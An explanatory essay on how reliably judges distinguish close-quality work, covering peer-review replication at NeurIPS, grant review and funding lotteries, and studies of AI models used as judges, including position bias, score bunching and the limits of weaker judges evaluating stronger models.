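Adding judges reduces the effect of both independent errors and one judge's national preference. An extra 3.4 points from one judge raises the average of nine judges by about 0.4 points, but would raise the average of 18 by about 0.2.

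Adding judges works only if they do not bring similar preferences. When the ISU enlarged its panels after 2002, the share of skaters with a compatriot judge rose from 53% to 69%. That might be an improvement if the preferences cancel out, as they roughly would in a contest between France and the United States with one judge from each country in both segments. It would not help a skater from a small country that seldom has a judge on the panel. A larger panel also gives little protection against vote trading, because most of the advantage then comes from judges from other countries.

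Running order and reputation are even harder to correct for, because they can bias all the jurors in the same direction. If 100 jurors heard the same twelve pianists in the same order, their combined ranking would be more precise but would still favor the later pianists.

Organizers can sometimes turn this kind of bias into random error, which averaging across judges reduces. Judges of essays, photographs or recorded music can each receive the entries without names and in a different random order, so an entry that comes early for one judge may come late for another. A live piano final has only one order, so its organizers would have to estimate the usual advantage of a late slot from past competitions and adjust the scores. Few finalists would be likely to accept an adjustment that changed the winner.

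## What duplicated peer review shows about picking the best papers

Unlike a piano final, which happens only once, peer review can be repeated by sending the same conference paper to two committees that work separately. Comparing their decisions shows how much the outcome depends on who did the judging. Researchers can also later count how often other papers cite the work, an outside check that few competitions have. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because a paper can gain them when its topic becomes fashionable, and they miss its use in industry or public policy. But they come mostly from people who had no part in the original decision.

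### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two committees with separate reviewers, normally at least three per committee. The table shows the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

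| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%.

When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, so a rerun with different reviewers would probably have replaced about half of the papers in the conference program. This estimate is rough because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers. A rerun could plausibly keep anywhere from 38% to 64% of the accepted papers.

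### Why the committees agreed so little

Cortes and Lawrence attribute the inconsistency mainly to differences of opinion. They split each review score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation that remained after they removed strictness, so one reviewer's score had a reliability of about 0.50.

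This explanation seems incomplete. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average scores of two independent groups of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference on these assumptions, its two committees agreed on just over 60% of accepted papers. In the real experiment, the committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, two committees with that correlation would agree on about 51% of the papers they accept, which is almost exactly the rate in the real experiment.

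Reviewers on the same committee discussed papers before the final decision, which may have moved their scores closer together without moving them closer to the other committee's scores. The model would have attributed much of that agreement to the paper's quality, since 90% of papers had no second committee to compare with. If the correlation of 0.55 is the better measure, a single independent reviewer had a reliability of only about 0.29.

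### The 2021 repeat

NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier as the conference grew. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment that year and analyzed 882 duplicated papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). This time the committees did not know about it.

The two committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. That figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers the rate is 27%, close to the 2014 result. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed in a rerun. This experiment covered five times as many papers as the 2014 one, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. There is no sign that the conference's growth made decisions less consistent.

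Beygelzimer and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the conference accepted more or fewer papers. They used the chairs' notes on which decisions could easily have gone one step up or down.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would reject | Same share with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or "spotlights" | 3% | 89% | 97% |
| Actual decisions, minus borderline acceptances | 16% | 63% | 84% |
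| Actual decisions | 23% | 51% | 77% |
| Actual decisions, plus borderline rejections | 34% | 43% | 66% |

The committees did about a third better than random choice at the actual acceptance rate, but only 8% better when picking the top 3%. One committee picked 29 papers for this top group and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected from random choice.

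The average scores from the two committees correlated at 0.586. If each committee had picked the papers with the highest averages, about seven would probably have been on both lists, instead of three. The difference may be luck. But the chairs also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, and opinions on that may vary more than opinions on whether the paper is sound.

Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the chair preferred the other committee's. Some disputes arose because one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Extra reviewers would help catch such problems but would not settle differences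 in taste. In a survey from the same year, even coauthors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

### Whether reviewers are better at finding poor papers

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited the submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewing had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

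Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, and this range restriction explains part of the contrast. If scores follow a bell curve and relate to citations in the same way at every level, and a conference accepts the top quarter of papers, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation of 0.05 is lower, but the remaining difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

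Publication also affects citations. Accepted papers came out earlier and probably gained citations from appearing at the conference. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn that the apparently strong relationship between scores and citations across all papers, accepted and rejected, is misleading. Comparing only accepted papers mostly avoids this problem, since they all appeared at the same conference.

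The problem remains for the rejected papers. Of the 680, 427 later appeared at another conference or in a journal, while the rest were available only online. If the rejected papers with better scores were more likely to find a good venue, some of their citations could have come from the venue. The correlation of 0.22 would then overstate how well reviewers recognized weak work.

The decisions themselves provide no evidence that rejections were more reliable than acceptances. A second committee confirmed about 82% of rejections and only 50% of acceptances, but mostly because rejections are more common. A random committee with the same acceptance rate would have confirmed about 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances. The second committee reversed each kind of decision about a third less often than the random one would have.

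Reviewers also rejected some very influential work. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

The evidence therefore shows only that the quality scores of accepted papers barely predicted their later citations. Reviewers also marked whether a paper might have a major impact, and those marks were somewhat informative, with a correlation of 0.16 with citations among these papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers both reassure reviewers and attract readers.

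The quality score may have done worse because it combined rigor, originality, clarity and significance, which each reviewer could weigh differently. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring these separately and agreeing in advance how to combine them. That should make committees more consistent, though they could still agree on the wrong papers. When their errors are inconsistent, an unusual paper that one committee rejects has a chance of being accepted by another.

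How much grant reviewers seem to agree can depend on how agreement is measured. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the best ones. Yet their scores were closer together for the best applications. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, any score of 2 or worse counted as a rejection, so two reviewers could give an application 2.5 and 4.5 and still agree to reject it.

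### How much grant reviewers agree

There is a similar dispute about grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, with no agreement between them. A proposal's result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Each reviewer was internally consistent, but they differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, according to a team member quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018).

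Erosheva and colleagues made their point about range restriction in reply to this study, whose 25 applications had all won funding and were in roughly the top 18%. In their own sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. The estimate fell to exactly zero once they had removed about the bottom third of the applications.

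That demonstration exaggerates the effect, because Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to choose the best applications and to measure reliability. In Pier's study, earlier NIH panels chose the applications and new reviewers scored them. If a panel with a reliability of 0.61 picks the top 18%, a new reviewer's scores for the winners should have a reliability of about 0.21, assuming the usual noise. If the panel picked the top 18% perfectly, the winners would vary less and the reliability would be about 0.10. The plausible range for Pier's estimate is 0 to 0.14, so range restriction explains much of the low agreement, though perhaps not all.

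Erosheva and colleagues are right that this result does not make all peer review arbitrary. But a funder with money for only one proposal in ten has to choose among the best, so low reliability in that group matters.

Discussion does not necessarily solve the problem. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so each panel had reached a consensus that the others did not share. The same kind of effect could explain why the NeurIPS committees agreed less than Cortes and Lawrence's model predicted.

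Duplicating whole panels is expensive, so most studies compare individual reviewers instead. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability even though its reviewers differed least in their scores. Its scores also varied little between applications, so this is another case of range restriction.

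These funders would need an estimated 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, but they used three to five on average. Replacing the reviewers would probably not help much, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Specialists in an application's field disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers did. They may have noticed more to argue about, in which case their reviews could still be more valid.

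### Whether scores predict results among funded grants

Agreement between reviewers would matter less if their scores predicted which research turned out well. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a 2015 study in which Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores consistently led to more successful research, as measured by publications, citations and patents.

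Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants with percentile scores of 20 or better (lower is better). They excluded grants with worse scores because the NIH now seldom funds them. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant with more than the median of 128 citations and one without, choosing the one with the better score would be right about 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

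Both findings can be true. Li and Agha's data included grants with scores worse than 40, so it covered a wider range of quality. A sample that large can also show a relationship that holds on average but is nearly useless for predicting how one grant will turn out.

A weak relationship can still be useful to an organization that makes thousands of choices. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point of improvement in score was associated with 9.6 more citations on average, while individual grants typically differed from the prediction by about 600 citations. If the NIH could fund only half of these grants, choosing them by score instead of at random would gain about 50 citations per grant. Reviewers' judgment may not explain all of that gain. Citations became more common over the decades while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more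 citations. Li and Agha found that differences between years did not affect their result, but Fang and colleagues could not adjust for them.

Grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but scores from 3 to 20 did little to distinguish between grants. This fits the bell-curve model, in which the largest gaps are between the best few items. Reviewers may be able to recognize a handful of exceptional proposals but not rank the many good ones just below them.

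Neither study could measure how much reviewers gained by rejecting the other applications, because nobody knows what those projects would have produced with NIH money.

### Drawing lots between close proposals

Fang and Casadevall's *Research Funding* (2016) proposes a modified lottery, in which reviewers identify the worthwhile proposals and a random draw determines which of them are funded. It calls the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". A lottery could save reviewers time and avoid long arguments over borderline proposals, where personal biases may determine the result. Funders in New Zealand, Germany and Austria have tried versions of it.

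The size of the lottery matters. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could draw from the whole top 20%, which would discard any useful information in the scores. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for proposals near the funding line. Heyard, Ott and colleagues developed a method for identifying those proposals (*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, 2021).

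Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6. A statistical model then estimates every proposal's quality, allowing for strict and generous members and for random error. For each pair of proposals, the model gives the probability that one is better than the other. A proposal's expected rank is

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all its rivals, of the probability that the rival is better

Suppose proposal A has a 60% chance of being better than B and a 90% chance of being better than C, and B has an 80% chance of being better than C. The expected rank of A is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5, that of B is 1.8, and that of C is 2.7. A and B are close together, and C is clearly behind.

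If there is money for seven proposals, the provisional funding line is the seventh-best expected rank. The model also gives each proposal a 50% credible interval, a range of ranks that has a 50% chance of containing the true one. The panel funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. Proposals whose intervals overlap the line can go into a lottery if the panel decides to hold one.

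Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method funded five, rejected five and put the other four into a draw for the last two places. In science and engineering, it again put four proposals into a draw for two places. The other three panels needed no draw because the gap at the funding line was clear enough.

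These lotteries are small partly because they use narrow 50% intervals. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% level a political choice, made to limit the number of proposals in the draw. At that level, a proposal just outside the lottery can have nearly a 25% chance of belonging on the other side of the funding line. A 95% interval would lower that chance but put many more proposals into the draw.

As with medal classes for wine, some proposals will still narrowly miss a cutoff. The consequences are milder here, because a proposal that just misses guaranteed funding still has a 50% chance of being funded in these examples.

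The model also ranks proposals slightly better than simple averages do. In simulations with 50 proposals and ten panel members, where Heyard and colleagues knew the true order, it reduced the average squared error in rank from 4.3 to 3.7. However, the simulated judges had no shared errors. If a whole panel undervalues risky research, the model will rank those proposals low because of their low scores, even if they are good, and they will never reach the lottery.

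## How model judges handle answers of similar quality

Researchers can study close decisions in much more detail with model judges than with conference peer reviewers. A model can score thousands of answers and then score them all again, whereas duplicating a conference's peer review takes hundreds of volunteers.

### What the 80% figure left out

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues concluded that strong model judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people match one another. That figure leaves out ties. Including ties and verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places lowered GPT-4's agreement with people on the first round of questions to 66%, and agreement between people to 63%. Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, probably including many of the closest ones.

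Some of the human preferences were also weak. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had perhaps missed an error, while others may have seen little difference between the answers.

The remaining comparisons still mixed easy pairs with hard ones, and that mix affects how well a judge appears to perform. In Landesberg's study, adding one deliberately bad answer to each set raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the judge was no better at ranking the good answers. Excluding ties, it chose correctly in 98% of pairs that included a bad answer and in 68% of the others.

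### Choosing the best of four answers

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. Each prompt had four serious answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote three, one of them under different instructions, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. According to the paper, GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random.

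The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would achieve.

The overall correlation is higher because some prompts received four good answers and others four poor ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's. A judge can reach a respectable correlation by giving higher scores on prompts where the answers were generally good, but that does not help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Based on these figures, only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47 correlation comes from distinguishing between answers to the same prompt.

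Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns are close to each other, as the bell-curve model of selection predicts. A developer estimating how much best-of-n selection will help should therefore measure the correlation within prompts. In a pilot that drew four answers from a single model, as developers often do, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but captured only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the true share could be quite different.

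### Where the reference scores came from

All these results depend on the reference scores, which Landesberg acknowledges are only a proxy for true quality. The scores came from an earlier project, apparently the one Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which used matching sets of Chatbot Arena prompts and answers. In that project, GPT-5, not human voters, produced the reference scores by rating each answer once, at a setting that lets its ratings vary from run to run.

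If the scores are the same, the study measures agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people. GPT-5.2 may lead the table partly because it tends to favor the same answers as GPT-5, its predecessor. Noise in the reference scores would also make every judge look worse. If half the variation among a prompt's reference scores were random, even a judge that ranked the answers perfectly by their true quality would seem to capture only 71% of the possible gain.

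GPT-5's poor result against its own scores is also hard to explain. In a separate pilot of 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 80% of the possible gain by scoring each answer once, compared with 21% in the main test. The judge in the earlier project was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, and a judge of that quality would fit the main result better. If the main scores did come from a weaker model, the 21% would not describe GPT-5. A high overall correlation would still be a poor guide to how well a judge selects the best answer, because the other judges also show a gap between the two.

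Disagreement about taste can't fully explain the weakness, because it also appeared in one of Landesberg's tests where each answer was either right or wrong. On those 512 mathematics problems, the correlation within problems was 0.30 and selection captured about 30% of the possible gain.

### Why scores bunch together

In Landesberg's main test, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received identical scores. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 whole numbers available.

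*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found similar bunching in 12 other models. Each model rated two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected, and scored every answer ten times. On a ten-point scale, most scores fell between about 7 and 9. Some models gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers seem strong when a judge sees them alone.

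The scores also changed from run to run. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most common score in 70 to 80% of runs, while the least consistent did so in 40 to 50%. When most scores are within two or three points of each other, a one-point change can easily reverse the order of two answers.

A finer scoring scale helps a little. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same as the other answer in the rest. On a ten-point scale, it scored the preferred answer higher in 61% of pairs and lower in 12%. The finer scale broke many ties, and about 72% of the extra verdicts favored the preferred answer.

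Girrbach and colleagues' main remedy uses information that a printed score throws away. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. The remedy averages the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities:

score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 10% chance of a 7, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9. For another answer, the chances are 5%, 50% and 45%. The most likely printed score is 8 in both cases, but the scores weighted by probability are 8.2 and 8.4. The weighted score is also the same every time, because it does not depend on which number the model happens to write.

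Across ten sets of paired answers, weighted scores raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Microsoft's Phi-4. In a harder test, the judges ranked 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with GPT-5-mini's. Weighted scores raised Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini from 0.30 to 0.45. Under bell-curve assumptions, Llama went from ordering about 60% of pairs the way GPT-5-mini did to about 65%, but it still put about a third of pairs in the opposite order.

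Weighted scores fail for some models. They lowered the average accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B from 74% to 64% and made its rankings of the 22 answers slightly worse than random. Qwen's internal activity still contained useful information, because a simple classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained on it, using pairs of better and worse answers, reached 78% accuracy. A developer would need to test which method works for a particular judge.

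Breaking ties does not guarantee better choices. On 500 prompts, Landesberg scored each answer five times and used the average. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48% to 51%. The judge probably could not rank many of the tied answers at all.

### Direct comparison of close answers

Showing the judge both answers at once should help if it can see differences that its scores don't reflect. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. With separate scores, 60% of pairs tied and selection captured 21% of the possible gain. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, 4% tied and selection captured 61%. Both figures benefit from 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately bad answer.

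In 3,662 pairs, the answers tied when scored separately but had different reference scores. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it chose a winner in nearly all pairs and was right 79% of the time. It was least accurate when the reference scores were close, so direct comparison helped least with the most similar answers.

If GPT-5 also produced the reference scores, its success in direct comparisons partly measures how often it agrees with its own earlier scores. People might not prefer the answers it scored higher.

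Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. The judge compared all six possible pairs, and the answer with the best record won. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the possible gain this way, compared with 26% when it scored the answers separately. GPT-5 captured 69% by comparison and 80% by scoring. The comparisons also used at least twice as much text. The samples, 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, were too small to prove that scoring is better, but the results show that a developer can't assume a gain on pairs will carry over to larger sets.

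### Asking the judge how sure it is

Another way to handle close answers is to find the prompts where the judge is likely to choose badly and send those to a better judge. The obvious signal, the gap between the two highest scores, was almost useless in Landesberg's data because the top scores nearly always tied.

Asking the judge for a range as well as a score was a better way to choose which prompts to recheck than using the gap between scores. A better judge would have improved results 3.6 times as much on the fifth of prompts with the widest ranges as on the fifth with the narrowest. Rechecking the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges gave 26% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given, compared with 5% when prompts were chosen by the gap between scores. Scoring each answer several times and measuring how much the scores varied worked about equally well.

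The judge's ranges were too narrow. They were meant to contain the right value 95% of the time but did so only 74% of the time. Telling the judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts.

### Why order matters more when answers are close

When comparing two answers, many model judges favor the one in a particular position. Thurstone's formula shows why this does the most harm in close comparisons. Suppose a judge adds a bonus equal to half its judging noise to whichever answer comes first. If one answer is better by three times the noise, it wins 99% of the time when it comes first and 96% when it comes second. If the gap is half the noise, the better answer wins 76% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second.

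Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by running GPT-3.5 twice on each question to get two similar answers, then showing them to a model judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. As a judge, GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 24% and chose whichever answer came first in 75%. The test is difficult, since even people could not tell some of the answers apart, but best-of-n selection often involves answers this similar.

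Newer judges still have the problem, as Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests of position preference showed.

Evaluators commonly ask the model twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. This stops position from deciding the result, but it would have turned 35% of GPT-4's verdicts in this test into ties. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgments raised its consistency to 77.5%, though Zheng and colleagues caution that the more consistent verdicts might not be more accurate.

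### How closely experts agree

Model judges would look less weak if experts found the same comparisons just as hard. In GDPval, professionals agreed with the automated grader almost as often as with one another.

For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) collected full rankings instead of single choices. They had 47 business experts write 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers. Six leading AI models answered each task, and two experts independently ranked the six answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Grading one task took about five hours.

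The two experts' rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.34, so they put about 67% of pairs in the same order. They agreed more when they checked each answer against a list of requirements, and the resulting rankings had a tau of 0.43.

A model judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Its tau with a single expert was 0.47, which means the two ordered about 74% of pairs the same way. Arnal and colleagues think this agreement overstates the judge's ability, because it gave the best models higher scores than the experts did and the worst models lower ones. Spreading the scores out this way is a flaw, but it doesn't change their order, so it can't explain the agreement between rankings.

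A better reason for caution is that the six models differed greatly in overall quality. The experts gave Anthropic's Fable 5 an average rank of 2.1 and Mistral Large 4.9. A Thurstone model fitted to the six average ranks suggests that a judge who put the models in the same order every time, without reading any answers, would match an individual expert on about 71% of pairs. DeepSeek's agreement rate of 74% is only slightly higher, and DeepSeek could have achieved most of it by recognizing answers from generally stronger models, perhaps by their style or thoroughness.

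The model judge also could not have scored much higher. Under bell-curve assumptions, a judge that perfectly tracked the experts' shared opinions would still match an individual expert on only about 75% of pairs, because individual rankings are so noisy. Agreement with single experts therefore can't show whether a model judge is good at close comparisons. Testing that would require many experts to rank the same few answers, so that their average ranking became a reliable reference.

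The same fitted model predicts that an expert would prefer Fable 5 to Mistral Large about 91% of the time, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 only about 57%. The experts could still recognize a large gap in quality. For 33 tasks, the person who wrote the task also wrote an answer, and two other experts ranked it blind alongside the models' answers. The human answer came first in 74% of these rankings, compared with 14% expected by chance.

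People and models agree much more when they have a correct answer to check against. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and marked it right, partly right or wrong. The average kappa between annotators was 0.80, and half of the 54 model judges did about as well or slightly better. The annotators had to pass a test first, which would have raised their agreement. The task was also to grade answers rather than rank them, so two correct answers could both receive full marks.

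Long, argumentative work can still be difficult to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had AI models take the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal, which includes writing a legal judgment. Model judges' evaluations often differed from those of the official examining committee.

### Ranking whole systems

A judge that often picks the wrong answer to a single prompt can still identify which AI system is better on average, because its random errors cancel over thousands of prompts. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano to compare five systems, and its raw scores put 91% of pairs in the right order. When Landesberg later used the same model to choose between individual answers, it captured only 2% of the possible gain.

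The 91% somewhat overstates how well the judge ranks similar answers, because one of the five systems gave deliberately unhelpful ones. If the judge always ranked that system last, it was right about 85% of the time on the other pairs. Adjusting the scores with a sample of GPT-5's ratings and the length of each answer raised overall accuracy to 94%.

Averaging did not remove the judge's shared errors. GPT-4.1-nano's raw scores were so biased that, in 50 runs, 95% confidence intervals based on them never contained a system's true average. Even after the adjustment, the scores overrated the unhelpful system by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale.

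In EuroExec, a sample of about 100 tasks was typically enough for the experts' average scores to distinguish each model from the next at the 1% significance level, even though two experts often disagreed about a single task. DeepSeek ranked the six models in the same order as the experts.

Public leaderboards apply the same idea to votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor sends a message to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. The table shows how many direct votes, excluding ties, it takes for the leader's margin to exceed the 95% margin of error.

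| Leader's share of votes | Votes needed | Leader's votes to remove for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 | 19 |
| 55% | 384 | 38 |
| 52% | 2,401 | 96 |
| 51% | 9,604 | 192 |

A leaderboard can separate two very similar models if it collects enough votes, but someone who can add or delete votes could still erase a small lead. If a model wins 51% of the votes, removing 2% of the total, all from votes for that model, would produce a tie. Removing 2% at random would almost never do so, so the lead can withstand ordinary noise. A model that wins 51% of votes is also hardly better for any one user, since the other model gives the preferred reply almost as often.

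Real leaderboards also use each model's results against other opponents, so they can need fewer direct votes. The calculation assumes that voters are independent and the mix of questions stays the same.

First place can change with the mix of questions or judges. Fable 5 led EuroExec overall, solving 57% of tasks by the experts' standard to GPT-5.5's 51%, but it came second on the 100 hardest tasks. The ten strictest experts' judgments also showed no clear difference between the two models, although Arnal and colleagues note that this could be chance in a small sample.

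## Judging work that the judge could not have produced

A judge may fail to rank two proofs correctly because they are almost equally good, or because the judge doesn't understand the mathematics. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first case, where judges do rate the better work higher on average but noise hides the difference. As AI systems overtake the people and models that supervise them, lack of understanding may become the bigger problem, and adding more judges doesn't solve it.

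### Small gaps and unrecognized quality

Thurstone's formula can describe both problems with one extra number, k, for how well the judge recognizes quality:

P(correct) = Φ( k·g / (√2·s) )

As before, g is the quality gap and s is the judging noise. When k is 1, the judge's typical impression rises point for point with true quality, as assumed in the original formula. When k is 0, the judge's impressions are unrelated to quality. A negative k means better work tends to seem worse, which could happen when a judge compares a short correct proof with a long, polished wrong one.

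The table shows how often the better work wins when each judge has a noise of 0.5.

| Situation | k | Quality gap | One judge | Eleven independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 1 | 0.36 | 69% | 95% |
| Quality not recognized | 0 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Better work seems slightly worse | −0.2 | 3 | 20% | 0.2% |

Eleven judges are nearly enough to settle the close contest correctly. They don't help when k is 0, and they make the wrong result almost certain when k is negative. In the last row, about four-fifths of the judges would also agree with one another, and that agreement could easily be mistaken for expertise.

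Skating and wine judging are better evidence about whether judges can detect small differences in quality than about whether they fail to recognize good work. A skating judge doesn't need to be able to land a quadruple jump to see a fall, and a wine judge doesn't need to know how to make wine. Such judges still miss some things, however large the difference in quality, as the rhythmic gymnastics judges did when they overlooked most of the faults in a routine. But checking a proof or a legal argument takes much of the same knowledge as writing one, so a judge who couldn't have written it may be unable to check it.

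Sometimes a judge lacks information rather than skill. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. A model judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

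Using a more expensive judge did not make up for leaving out the source text. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive costing at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On a set of claims that were supposed to follow from a source, the judges scored 57 to 59% without the source, where chance is 50%, and 78 to 80% with it. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% as many errors as were found with the whole source.

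Feedback from an uninformed judge can make answers worse. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them in response to a judge that could not see the task, they met 70%. When the model was simply told to revise, without feedback, its answers met 87%.

### How many expert labels a weaker judge can save

More information doesn't help a judge that can't understand it. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model answers correctly. Having experts check the answers is expensive. Using a model as the judge costs less, but it may know less than the model it is checking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such a judge can help.

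A judge that is weaker than the models it ranks can reverse their order if the developer relies on it alone. Suppose the judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks those extra right answers as wrong. It marks the models' wrong answers as correct, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

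A developer can correct this bias by having experts score a random sample of the answers. The developer averages the judge's scores over a large number of answers, then adjusts that average by the mean difference between the experts' scores and the judge's in the sample. If the judge gives model A 95% overall but scores the sample 10 points higher than the experts do, the corrected estimate is 85%.

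The number of expert labels that this method saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts and the true ones:

largest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

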